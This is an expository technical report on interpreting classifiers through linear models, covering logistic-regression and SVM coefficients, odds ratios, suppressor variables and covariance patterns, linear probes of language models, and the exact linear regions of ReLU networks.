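# Explaining Nonlinear Classifiers with Linear Models: Coefficients, Decision Boundaries and Local Linearity

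## Linear classifiers, nonlinear classifiers and explanations: the basic terms

A classifier is a rule, usually learned from labelled examples, that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label an email "spam" or "not spam", or assign a photograph to one of a thousand kinds of object. The input is a list of numbers called features, such as word counts, pixel brightnesses or entries on a loan application. Most classifiers compute a numerical score from the features, then convert it into a class or a probability. In a linear classifier, the score is a weighted sum of the features, so a reader can see how much each feature adds. In a neural network, the score depends on the features in a much more complicated way. A common approach is to explain one output at a time by approximating the network near the corresponding input with a linear model and interpreting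 the linear model instead.

In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) distinguish transparency, where people can inspect the model itself, from explainability, where an algorithm explains a model's predictions, typically after training. They place simple stand-in models under explainability and warn that such explanations can be misleading, unstable or open to manipulation.

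### Linear classifiers

For an input x with features x₁, x₂ and so on, the linear score is

w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b.

The numbers w₁, w₂ and so on are the coefficients, which many papers call weights, and the constant b is the intercept. With two classes, the classifier assigns one class when the score is positive and the other when it is negative. The inputs whose score is exactly zero form the decision boundary. This boundary is a straight line with two features, a plane with three, and a hyperplane, which is also flat, with more.

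Suppose a lender uses the score 3x₁ − 4x₂ − 1 to sort applicants into "will repay" and "will default", where x₁ is yearly income and x₂ is existing debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars. An applicant with an income of $30,000 and a debt of $10,000 has a score of 9 − 4 − 1 = 4 and falls in the "will repay" class. Another $10,000 of income would add 3 to any applicant's score, whatever their income or debt.

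Logistic regression turns such a score into a probability with an S-shaped function:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)).

The applicant's score of 4 gives a probability of 0.982. Solving the formula for the score gives ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds, so in logistic regression the score is the log-odds and each coefficient is the change in log-odds per unit of its feature. Raising e to a coefficient gives the odds ratio familiar from medical studies. Training picks the coefficients and intercept that make the observed labels most probable. The probability is 0.5 exactly when the score is 0 (Ng and Ma, 2019, *CS229 Lecture Notes*), so the decision boundary is flat even though the probability follows an S-curve.

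How far an input lies from the boundary follows from a short argument, which Adams, in *Classifying by Maximizing the Margin*, sets out. Take any two points on the boundary. Both satisfy w·x = −b, so w times their difference is zero, which means that w is perpendicular to the boundary. The shortest way from the boundary to an input x therefore runs along w. Write x as its nearest boundary point plus r steps of length one in the direction w/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w (the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients). Multiplying through by w gives w·x = −b + r‖w‖, and so

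r = (w·x + b) / ‖w‖.

This is the signed distance, which is positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other. For the lender, ‖w‖ = √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the applicant's distance is 4/5 = 0.8, or $8,000. The nearest point on the boundary is an income of $25,200 and a debt of $16,400.

Doubling every coefficient and the intercept raises the applicant's score from 4 to 8 but doesn't change the boundary, the predicted class or the applicant's distance from the boundary. The logistic probability rises from 0.982 to 0.9997. A large score by itself therefore doesn't show that an input is far from the boundary.

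A linear support vector machine (SVM) uses the distance to choose its boundary. If one flat boundary separates the two classes in the training data, usually many do, and the SVM picks the one with the widest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. Because rescaling w and b together changes no distance, Adams fixes the scale so that the nearest examples have scores of +1 or −1. The margin is then 1/‖w‖, so the SVM finds the smallest ‖w‖ that puts every example on its correct side with a score of at least 1 in absolute value. Only the nearest examples, called support vectors, determine the result. If no flat boundary separates the data, a "soft margin" version allows violations, with a penalty that the user sets. An SVM's score is not a log-odds, because its training doesn't use probabilities.

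### Neural networks, gradients and tangent models

A neural network computes its score in layers. Each layer applies a linear map to the numbers it receives and passes each result through a simple nonlinear function, called a unit. The nonlinear step is necessary because two linear maps in a row, W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, multiply out to (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂), which is another linear map. The same holds for any number of linear maps in a row.

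The most common example of such a function in this literature is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(z, 0). It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so its slope is 1 above zero and 0 below. If the lender replaces 3x₁ with 3·max(x₁ − 2, 0), extra income adds nothing below $20,000 and 3 points per $10,000 above it, so income no longer has a single coefficient that applies to every applicant.

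What remains is a coefficient at one input. The gradient is the list of rates at which the score changes as each feature changes, taken at one input x₀. For a linear score the gradient is w everywhere. For a network f it generally varies from input to input, and together with the score at x₀ it defines the tangent model:

t(x) = f(x₀) + ∇f(x₀)·(x − x₀),

where ∇f(x₀) is the gradient. This is the linear model with the same value and the same gradient as the network at x₀, which mathematicians know as the first-order Taylor approximation.

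Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, borrowed the reading of linear classifiers in just this way. They began with a linear score for images, in which the size of each coefficient gives the importance of its pixel. They then took the tangent model of an image network at one photograph and read the sizes of its slopes in the same manner. The idea was older. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, had proposed the gradient of the class probability as an explanation of a single decision. (For a logistic output that gradient is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the score, so it points the same way but shrinks as the classifier becomes certain.)

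One of their examples shows why a separate explanation for each input is useful. The classifier had to distinguish the flower *Iris versicolor* from two other species. The gradients showed that *Iris setosa* has smaller petals than *Iris versicolor* and *Iris virginica* has larger ones, so a single coefficient for petal size could not express both differences.

A gradient describes the classifier more than the input. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, a 2017 paper on image explanations, defines a local explanation as a rule that predicts a model's response near one input, and the tangent model fits that definition well. But the paper also notes that a linear classifier's gradient is w for every image, so it cannot show what matters in a particular image.

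### Three ways to a linear model

Differentiating the network, as above, is one way to get a linear model from a nonlinear one, but it requires a gradient, which some classifiers don't have.

A surrogate is a simple model fitted to the outputs of another model in order to explain it. Fitting one requires only the other model's outputs. The user runs that model on many inputs and fits a linear model to the results. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that gives more weight to inputs close to the one being explained. Kernel SHAP, another widely used method, also fits a linear model.

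The remaining way is to freeze part of the network. Many networks multiply one quantity computed from the input by another. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, attention weights set how much the processing at one word draws on each of the other words, and normalization steps divide by a number that depends on the input. Holding all such factors at the values they take on one input makes the rest of the computation linear, and the result is a frozen linear map. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, built such maps for whole language models and reproduced their output at the chosen input with a relative error of about one in a million. Each map matched the model only at that input and failed at nearby ones.

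A function of one variable can show how the three results differ. Swish, a unit in some language models, computes x·sigmoid(x), where sigmoid is the S-shaped curve used in logistic regression. Its value is 1.762 at x = 2 and 1.871 at x = 2.1.

| Linear model of Swish at x = 2 | Slope | Value at 2 | Value at 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent model | 1.091 | 1.762 | 1.871 |
| Surrogate, least squares on x = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.998 | 1.856 | 1.956 |
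| Frozen linear map, sigmoid held at 0.881 | 0.881 | 1.762 | 1.850 |

The tangent model and the frozen map are both anchored, which means they reproduce the output exactly at the input under study. Their slopes differ by about a fifth because the frozen map ignores how the sigmoid factor changes with x. The surrogate is not anchored here, and its slope depends on where the user samples. If it were fitted only to x = 1, 2 and 3, its slope would be 1.063. So "the coefficient of x" can mean the effect of a very small change in x, the trend over a chosen set of inputs, or the multiplier in one particular computation.

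The omission matters more in language models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) freezes attention patterns and normalization to compute exact direct effects of one component on another, and acknowledges that these leave out any effect on the attention patterns. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, found a related gap in the language model GPT-2 small. Components in its first layer received a large share of the credit on every prompt, even when the prompt did not contain the task under study, so a large contribution to the output did not prove that a component mattered for that task.

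### What an explanation can be right about

Calling an explanation "correct" may mean that it matches the model, that it matches the process that produced the data, or that it helps the person reading it. An explanation can do one of these without doing the others.

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the model's outputs over a stated set of inputs. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measures it as the average squared difference between the two predicted probabilities, and shows that the result depends on the inputs chosen. He trained a small network on a two-feature problem, picked 50 inputs for which its predicted probability was close to 0.5, and fitted a logistic surrogate around each. The average squared difference was 0.054 over the whole sampled neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the input being explained.

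Faithfulness is whether the explanation correctly states what the model's output depends on. High fidelity does not guarantee it. Suppose the lender's model uses only income, and rent is always a third of income in the lender's records. A surrogate that uses only rent can match the model on every record, but changing only an applicant's rent would not change the model's output. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines when one language model can stand in for another, treats it as a critical failure when two models agree on outputs but not on the inputs behind them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe fidelity in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* as one of several tests of faithfulness, and it rests on the assumption, false in the lender example, that models with the same predictions reason in the same way.

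Usage varies, and some papers treat the two words as synonyms. There is also no single accepted test of faithfulness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For example, one test keeps only the words that an explanation marks as important and checks that the prediction stays the same, while another deletes those words and checks that the prediction changes. If a review contains two words that are each enough to produce the prediction, an explanation that marks only one of them does well on the first test and badly on the second.

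An explanation may match the model and still be wrong about the world, if only because a good surrogate reproduces the model's mistakes. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate accounted for 92 percent of the variation in the network's outputs but only 67 percent of the variation in actual costs. The network accounted for 87 percent of the variation in actual costs, and a linear model trained directly on the data accounted for 78 percent, making it a better linear description of those costs than the surrogate.

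Whether an explanation should match the model or the data depends on its use. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare two ways of computing attributions, numbers that assign each feature a share of one output. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality without using body mass index. One method gave body mass index no share because the model didn't use it, while the other gave it some because it correlates with features the model did use. They argue that a rejected loan applicant needs the first method, which is true to the model, because changing a feature the model doesn't use won't change the decision. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares little about the particular model, so the second method may be more useful.

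An explanation's usefulness to the reader is separate from its truth. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that a linear model in which hundreds of features contribute may be of no use to a person, even if they can see every coefficient. An explanation can also be useful but false. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and would perform better, although the highlighted text had nothing to do with the model's output.

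Different kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Derivations and theorems establish what a linear explanation can reveal about any model that meets their assumptions. Experiments with known answers test faithfulness directly, but only if researchers design the network as well as the data, because a network with perfect accuracy may not have learned the rule that generated the labels (*AttributionLab*, 2023). On ordinary trained models, researchers can measure fidelity, or delete features and observe the output, which tests faithfulness only partly. Training experiments show whether a network can be trained to match its linear explanation more closely, and interventions inside language models test whether a component affects the output. Only experiments with people can settle whether an explanation helps its reader, and checking whether an explanation matches the world requires independent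 knowledge of how the data arose.

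## What the coefficients of a linear classifier mean

A coefficient in a linear score is the amount the score changes when its feature rises by one unit and every other feature stays the same. This interpretation is exact, and it is the main reason people consider linear classifiers easy to explain. But readers usually also want to know how far a feature moves a probability, which feature matters most, or which features are related to the class at all, and none of this follows from the coefficient alone.

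### Log-odds, odds and probabilities

In logistic regression the score is the log-odds, so with two features

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂.

When x₁ increases by one unit and x₂ stays fixed, the log-odds change by β₁, because subtracting the original equation from the new one cancels the intercept and the β₂ term. Exponentiating this difference gives the ratio of the new odds to the old odds, exp(β₁). This odds ratio is the same for every input.

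If a feature's coefficient is β = 0.7, increasing the feature by one unit multiplies the odds by exp(0.7) ≈ 2.01. The resulting change in probability varies from input to input.

| Starting probability | Starting odds | Odds after one more unit | New probability | Slope at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.106 | 0.10 | 0.033 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.01 | 0.67 | 0.175 |
| 0.90 | 9.00 | 18.1 | 0.95 | 0.063 |

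The last column is the rate at which the probability rises with the feature. This rate is βp(1 − p), because the S-curve has slope p(1 − p) at probability p. It peaks at β/4 when p is 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The rate is accurate only for small changes in the feature. At a probability of 0.05 it is 0.033, but raising the feature by a full unit adds 0.046 to the probability because the curve gets steeper along the way.

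The same increase in a feature can change one person's classification but not another's, depending on their starting risk. Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, imagine two people who receive the same explanation, a coefficient of 1.61, or an odds ratio of 5. One more unit of the feature raises the first person's risk from 0.10 to 0.36 and the second's from 0.25 to 0.625, so only the second crosses the threshold of 0.5 into the "high-risk" class. Starting risk also matters in medicine. Van Amsterdam and Ranganath (2023), in *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models*, consider a drug that halves the odds of cardiovascular death. It lowers the risk by 15 percentage points for a patient whose untreated risk is 40 percent, but by less than half a point for a patient whose untreated risk is under 1 percent.

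An odds ratio also differs from a ratio of probabilities, although the two are close when the outcome is rare. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, illustrate this with clinical data on blood-pressure treatment and stroke. Treatment multiplied the probability of a stroke within five years by 0.6 in two groups of patients. The odds ratio was 0.60 in the group where 1.5 percent of untreated patients had a stroke, and 0.55 in the group where 20 percent did. Doctors would have to treat 167 patients in the first group to prevent one stroke, but only 13 in the second.

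Dervovic and colleagues propose replacing the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 1. A coefficient of 1.61 then adds 0.31 to the probability, up to the cut-off, whatever the person's starting probability. The resulting classifier is slightly different, and its probabilities matched observed frequencies a little less well on their credit data.

### Units, penalties and the length of the coefficient vector

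The lender's coefficients were 3 for income and −4 for debt, both per $10,000. If the lender records income in single dollars instead, the income coefficient becomes 0.0003 and no decision changes. Ranking features by the size of their coefficients therefore makes sense only if their units are comparable.

The usual remedy is standardization, which divides each feature by its standard deviation (a measure of how widely its values spread). Each coefficient then gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase. If incomes have a standard deviation of $20,000 and debts one of $5,000, the standardized coefficients are 6 and −2, so income now ranks above debt. But standardized coefficients depend on the applicants as well as the classifier. Among applicants with nearly equal incomes, the same rule would have a standardized income coefficient close to zero. Standardization also makes rare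 yes/no features look weak. A condition that affects 1 percent of people has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a coefficient of 3, which multiplies the odds by 20, shrinks to 0.3.

Many programs fit a linear classifier by minimizing the prediction error plus a penalty on the coefficients, most often a constant times the sum of their squares (an L2 penalty). The penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero, so an odds ratio from a penalized fit usually understates the association in the data. When a flat boundary separates the training classes perfectly, doubling every coefficient and the intercept raises the predicted probability of every correct label. The coefficients would therefore grow indefinitely without a penalty, so their final size reflects the penalty rather than the strength of any feature.

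When the fit includes a penalty on the coefficients, the choice of units also affects the predictions. Recording income in thousands of dollars instead of tens of thousands cuts its coefficient to a tenth and its squared penalty to a hundredth, so the penalty limits the model's use of income less. Standardizing the features before fitting removes this dependence on units, but it means choosing to treat one standard deviation of every feature alike.

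Some researchers ignore the length of the coefficient vector and interpret only its direction, w/‖w‖. Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017) do this in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, noting that the length depends on the range of the data and the strength of the penalty. For the lender's classifier, the direction is (0.6, −0.8). The direction determines the tilt of the decision boundary and the relative effects of the features, but odds ratios can't be calculated from it alone.

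The coefficients of a linear support vector machine (SVM) have a meaning between these two. Raising feature j by one unit moves an input by wⱼ/‖w‖ perpendicular to the boundary. An SVM's margin is 1/‖w‖, so this distance equals wⱼ margins. With a coefficient of 0.5, for example, raising the feature by two units moves an input by one margin. (With a soft margin, the margin is the distance from the boundary to the lines where the score is ±1, rather than to the nearest example.) Logistic coefficients do not by themselves have this geometric meaning.

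The SVM does not output a probability, so exp(wⱼ) is not an odds ratio, and a score of 2 does not correspond to any particular chance of being right. A user can fit an S-curve to the scores afterwards, but the odds ratios then depend on that fit. SVM coefficients also depend on the units of the features, because training minimizes ‖w‖ and a change of units changes which boundary has the widest margin.

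### How the other features change a coefficient

A coefficient measures how the classifier's score changes when one feature changes and every other feature in the model stays the same, so its value depends on which other features the model contains. In logistic regression, this is true even when the features are unrelated to one another.

Willard, Golchi and Moodie (2022) give an example in *Covariate Adjustment in Bayesian Adaptive Randomized Controlled Trials*. A trial assigns a treatment A by coin flip, and half of the patients have a trait X, independently of the treatment. The log-odds of the outcome are ln(5)·A + ln(10)·X. The table shows the probability of the outcome for each of the four combinations of A and X, and the averages over X.

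| | X = 0 | X = 1 | Average over X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without treatment | 0.500 | 0.909 | 0.705 |
| Probability with treatment | 0.833 | 0.980 | 0.907 |
| Odds ratio for treatment | 5 | 5 | 4.1 |

The treatment's odds ratio is 5 both for patients with the trait and for patients without it, but 4.1 for all patients together. In a logistic model with only the treatment, its coefficient would be ln(4.1) = 1.41. Adding the trait to the model raises that coefficient to ln(5) = 1.61, even though the trait is independent of the treatment and there is no confounding.

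The overall odds ratio comes from averaging probabilities and then taking log-odds, which gives a different result from averaging the log-odds directly. The two results differ by 0.28 among untreated patients and by 0.48 among treated patients, who are on a flatter part of the S-curve. The gap in log-odds between the groups therefore shrinks by 0.20, from 1.61 to 1.41.

Statisticians call the odds ratio non-collapsible. Colnet and colleagues define a collapsible measure as one whose value for a population is a weighted average of its values in the subgroups. The odds ratio here doesn't meet that definition, because it is 5 in both subgroups but 4.1 in the whole population. The difference in probability is collapsible. It is 0.333 without the trait and 0.071 with it, and the average, 0.202, is the difference for the whole population. Van Amsterdam and Ranganath point out that the gap between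 the subgroup and overall odds ratios grows with the other feature's association with the outcome. If X multiplied the odds by 100 instead of 10, the overall odds ratio would be about 3.7.

Both figures are correct. The odds ratio of 5 compares treated and untreated patients who have the same X, and 4.1 compares the treated and untreated populations. So a change in a logistic coefficient after a feature is added is not, by itself, evidence that the two features are correlated.

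When features do overlap, their coefficients are harder to determine. Suppose the lender's records list the same debt twice. The term −4x₂ is then equivalent to −2 on each copy, or to −14 on one and +10 on the other, and these models all fit the data equally well. An L2 penalty, which adds up squared coefficients, is smallest for −2 and −2, where it is 4 + 4, compared with 16 + 0 for −4 and 0. An L1 penalty, which adds up absolute sizes and tends to set many coefficients to exactly zero, is the same for both pairs. So a zero coefficient may mean only that another feature carries the same information.

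When features are near-copies rather than exact copies of each other, the fit has a single best solution, but small differences in the sample can change it substantially. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) analyses how strong correlations among features make fitted coefficients fluctuate from one data set to the next and alternate in sign. The standard check for this problem is the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of a feature's variation that the other features predict. For two features with a correlation of 0.9, the factor is 5.3.

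A low value does not guarantee a safe reading, however. In ordinary linear regression with two standardized features, the coefficient of the second is

β₂ = (r₂ − r₁₂r₁) / (1 − r₁₂²),

where r₁ and r₂ are the features' correlations with the outcome and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Take r₁ = 0.6, r₂ = 0.1 and r₁₂ = 0.3. The second feature rises with the outcome, but its coefficient is −0.09. The variance inflation factor here is only 1.10. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) reports a case of this kind at exactly that value, and explains why the check misses it: the factor depends only on how the features relate to each other, not on how they relate to the outcome.

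### Suppressors

If r₂ is zero, the formula gives β₂ = −r₁₂r₁/(1 − r₁₂²), which is not zero if the features are correlated and the first one predicts the outcome. A feature can therefore have a nonzero coefficient even though it is uncorrelated with the outcome, in which case it is called a suppressor.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, made the problem widely known with an example of two measurement channels. The first picks up a brain signal s, which differs between two experimental conditions, together with a disturbance d such as the heartbeat. The second picks up only the disturbance:

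x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

A linear score with coefficients w₁ and w₂ equals w₁(s + d) + w₂d, which rearranges to w₁s + (w₁ + w₂)d. The disturbance disappears only if w₂ = −w₁. The best coefficients are therefore (1, −1), up to a common factor, and the score is then exactly s.

Suppose s is +1 in one condition and −1 in the other, and d is Gaussian noise with the same variance as s. The sign of x₁ alone identifies the condition 84 percent of the time, while the sign of x₂ alone does no better than chance. A linear classifier that uses both channels is always right. Someone who reads coefficient sizes as evidence of where the signal is would wrongly conclude that the second channel carries as much of it as the first.

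*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) generalizes the derivation. If x₁ = a₁s + d₁ρ and x₂ = d₂ρ, where ρ is the disturbance, the best coefficients are 1/a₁ and −d₁/(a₁d₂). The ratio of the second to the first is −d₁/d₂. If the second channel registers the disturbance at half the strength of the first, its coefficient is twice as large in magnitude. If it registers the disturbance with the opposite sign, its coefficient is positive. Neither the size nor the sign of the second coefficient gives any information about the class.

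The noise doesn't have to cancel perfectly. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the two class averages differ only in the first channel, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best possible classifier puts twice as much weight on the second channel as on the first. Its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second.

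The effect weakens when the suppressor is a noisy measure of the disturbance. If x₂ = d + e, where e is independent noise, the best ratio of the suppressor's coefficient to the other is −var(d)/(var(d) + var(e)). When e has three times the variance of d, the suppressor's coefficient is a quarter the size of the other. How misleading the coefficients are in practice therefore depends on the noise in the data, which cannot be determined from the coefficients.

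Wilming and colleagues describe a plausible medical case in which the normal level of a disease marker differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the sex-specific baseline, so sex gets a nonzero coefficient, and a clinician may wrongly infer that sex is related to the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives age the same role in a model that uses blood pressure.

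*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) finds that whitening, which transforms the features to remove their correlations before the model is fitted, does not reliably avoid the problem. With several standard versions of whitening, the suppressor's coefficient remains nonzero even when there are only two features.

### The covariance pattern

Haufe and colleagues proposed a remedy for linear models that keeps the classifier and changes what people read. Multiply the covariance matrix of the features, Σ, by the coefficients:

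a = Σw.

The covariance matrix lists how each pair of features varies together, with the variances on its diagonal. If s and d are independent and each has variance 1, x₁ has variance 2, x₂ has variance 1, and their covariance is 1 because they share only d. The first entry of a is 2·1 + 1·(−1) = 1 and the second is 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0. So a = (1, 0), which correctly shows that only the first channel contains the signal.

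The multiplication works because each entry of Σw is the covariance between one feature and the model's output. In the example, the output is s, and x₂ does not vary with s. Haufe and colleagues call Σw the activation pattern, but this report calls it the covariance pattern to avoid confusion with the on/off patterns of ReLU networks. Haufe and colleagues prove that, for given coefficients, there is exactly one pattern for which the features equal the output times the pattern plus noise uncorrelated with the output. (The full formula also divides by the variance of the output, which changes only the scale here.) If the features are uncorrelated with each other and have equal variances, the pattern is proportional to the coefficients, and only then can people read one as the other.

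Haufe and colleagues tested the remedy on 100 simulated data sets, each with 64 channels arranged in a square. The class signal appeared in the upper and lower left corners, and a much stronger disturbance appeared in the upper left and upper right. Unpenalized coefficients had a correlation of 0.44 with the true signal map. An L1 penalty raised this to 0.65 and an L2 penalty to 0.76, but all three versions had large coefficients in the upper right corner, where there was no class signal. These false coefficients recurred across data sets, so they would have passed a significance test. The covariance patterns had correlations between 0.96 and 0.99 with the true map.

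The simulation had plenty of data and a signal that the models could extract well. With few samples, the covariances are hard to estimate, which Kia and colleagues consider the main practical limit of the method. The pattern's accuracy depends on how well the model's output isolates the signal. If a poorly trained model used coefficients of (1, −0.5), its output would be s + 0.5d and its pattern (1.5, 0.5), so the second channel would again appear to carry signal. The pattern also cannot separate two signals that occur together.

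The coefficients are used to extract the signal, for example to control a prosthesis, while the pattern shows where the signal appears, which a surgeon needs to know when deciding which tissue to spare. Either can be mistaken for the other. In the earlier example of a lender whose model uses only income, with rent always a third of income, the covariance pattern has a non-zero entry for rent, even though changing the recorded rent would not change the decision.

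*Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* (Angrick, Ottenhoff and colleagues, 2021) used covariance patterns to interpret a system that turned one participant's brain activity into audible, though not yet intelligible, speech. The patterns were strongest in frontal areas, and the paper concludes that the decoders rely mainly on frontal activity. The patterns are evidence that the decoded signal is present in those areas, but a decoder could also rely on channels elsewhere to cancel noise.

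Neither vector shows what causes what, because both come from the joint distribution of features and classes, and different causal structures can produce the same distribution. For example, a disease might raise a marker, or the marker might cause the disease. The data may look identical in both cases and yield the same coefficients and pattern, but lowering the marker would help patients only in the second. A coefficient does describe a causal effect within the classifier, which is how the score changes if someone edits one input and leaves the rest alone. Even this effect can differ from how the score changes when the measured quantity itself changes. In the two-channel example, increasing only x₂ by one lowers the score by one, but a stronger heartbeat raises both channels and leaves the score unchanged.

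### Classifiers trained on hidden activations

The same confusion arises in research on neural networks. Researchers often train a linear classifier, called a probe, on the numbers that a network computes in one of its middle layers, to find out whether those numbers carry some piece of information. The probe's coefficient vector is not necessarily the direction in which the network represents that information, though it can be mistaken for it.

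Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured the angles between the candidate directions. They recorded the internal states of two language models during step-by-step reasoning. They then inserted each state into a run where the model had to answer immediately, labelled the state by whether the answer was correct, and trained 150 probes to predict the label. They standardized every dimension so that the L2 penalty would treat them alike, then converted the coefficients back to the original units for the comparison. The median cosine between the coefficients and the covariance pattern (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.30 for one model and 0.23 for the other, which means angles of more than 70 degrees. The covariance pattern pointed in nearly the same direction as the difference between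 the two class averages (median cosine 0.99).

The coefficients were also less stable than the patterns. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times on overlapping sets of questions and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine similarity was 0.82 and 0.84 for the probe coefficients in the two models, and 0.99 for the patterns. The researchers therefore used class averages rather than probe coefficients to build directions for changing the models' behaviour.

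Neither direction shows that the network uses the information. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) removed features of the language model Gemma-2-2B that supported a toxicity probe but not the model's choice of next word. The probe's score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, but the next word never changed. Removing features that supported only the next word changed it every time and barely affected the probe's score. The separation was less clear for a truthfulness probe, where removing the probe's features changed the next word in a quarter of cases.

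### Are linear models interpretable by nature?

Dervovic and colleagues describe logistic regression as a prototype of the "inherently interpretable" model, one whose form yields useful explanations without further processing. But they object that people think in probabilities, while the coefficients are in log-odds. In a user study, they found that skilled participants also had this difficulty. This is a presentation problem, and a table of probabilities for typical cases can ease it.

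Wilming and colleagues argue that suppressor examples such as the sex-specific marker refute the idea that linear models are easy to interpret. In their 2026 paper, Haufe and colleagues add that the usual reading of coefficients implicitly assumes independent features, and that nobody can interpret even a simple model unambiguously without knowing how its data arose. They propose, as a minimum requirement, that a method should mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the class. Coefficients fail this requirement. Many explanation methods for neural networks also fail it, because when applied to a linear model they return the coefficients or something close to them. Haufe and colleagues concede that a sparse model, which has few non-zero coefficients, leaves fewer features to investigate, but any of those features may be a suppressor. *Minimizing False-Positive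 Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) starts from the same two-channel example and extends the covariance pattern to nonlinear models.

The critics are right about what coefficients show about the world, but their requirement is a poor test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model. In the two-channel example, an input of (1, 0) has a score of 1. Raising x₂ alone to 2 makes the score −1 and reverses the decision. Someone trying to predict or contest the classifier's output would not learn this from an explanation that left out x₂ because it is unrelated to the class. The coefficient of −1 fully and correctly describes how the score depends on x₂, and is false only if read as a statement about the signal.

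Many practical uses require knowing both whether a model's output depends on a feature and how the model uses that feature. An auditor who finds a non-zero coefficient for sex in a medical model knows that the output depends on the recorded sex. But the auditor can't tell from the coefficient alone whether the model uses sex as a sign of disease or to correct for a marker whose baseline differs between the sexes. In the second case, removing sex from the model would cause more false diagnoses among healthy people of the sex with the higher baseline.

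## The exact linear pieces of a neural network

A network of ReLU units consists of many linear classifiers, each applying in its own part of the input space. At almost every input, the network's score therefore has exact coefficients, like a linear classifier's, but they hold only within the part containing that input. How much a reader can learn from these coefficients depends on how large the parts are and how much the coefficients differ between them.

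### Multiplying the layers together

For any one input, a ReLU unit is either on and outputs z, the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, or off and outputs 0. The ReLU step therefore multiplies z by 1 or by 0. For a whole layer, these ones and zeros form a diagonal matrix D, and a network with one hidden layer computes

f(x) = W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂DW₁)x + (W₂Db₁ + b₂),

where W₁ and W₂ contain the weights of the two layers, and b₁ and b₂ their constants. As long as D stays the same, this is an ordinary linear score. Its coefficients, the local weights, are the entries of W₂DW₁, and its intercept, the local bias, is W₂Db₁ + b₂. With two hidden layers the local weights are W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁, and further layers extend the product in the same way.

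An input's on/off pattern, which papers usually call its activation pattern, records which units are on. A linear region is a set of inputs on which the network computes a single linear function. Several patterns can share one linear function, although researchers often treat patterns and regions as interchangeable. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) notes that this happens when every unit in one layer is off, because the score then stays constant whatever the earlier units do. Some patterns never occur. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two units that compute ReLU(x + y + 1) and ReLU(x + y). The second can't be on while the first is off, so only three of the four patterns exist.

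Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, turned this algebra into an explanation method called OpenBox. It runs an input through the network, records the on/off pattern and multiplies the layers together to get the local classifier. It also returns the inequalities that bound the region. Each first-layer unit contributes one inequality, which requires a linear function of the input to be positive if the unit is on and not positive if it is off. Given the first layer's pattern, the second layer's sums are also linear functions of the input, so its units contribute inequalities of the same kind, and so on through the network. The region is therefore convex with flat sides. Many of the inequalities are already implied by the others, and OpenBox removes these. The method also works for other units whose graphs consist of straight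 pieces.

Chu and colleagues tried the method on very small networks. One had two input features and 22 hidden units, which could produce about 4.2 million on/off patterns, but the 20,000 training examples produced only 266. Another, with ten hidden units, was trained to tell ankle boots from bags in small photographs and produced 78 of 1,024 possible patterns. Unlike LIME's surrogates, the local classifiers reproduced the networks' predictions exactly.

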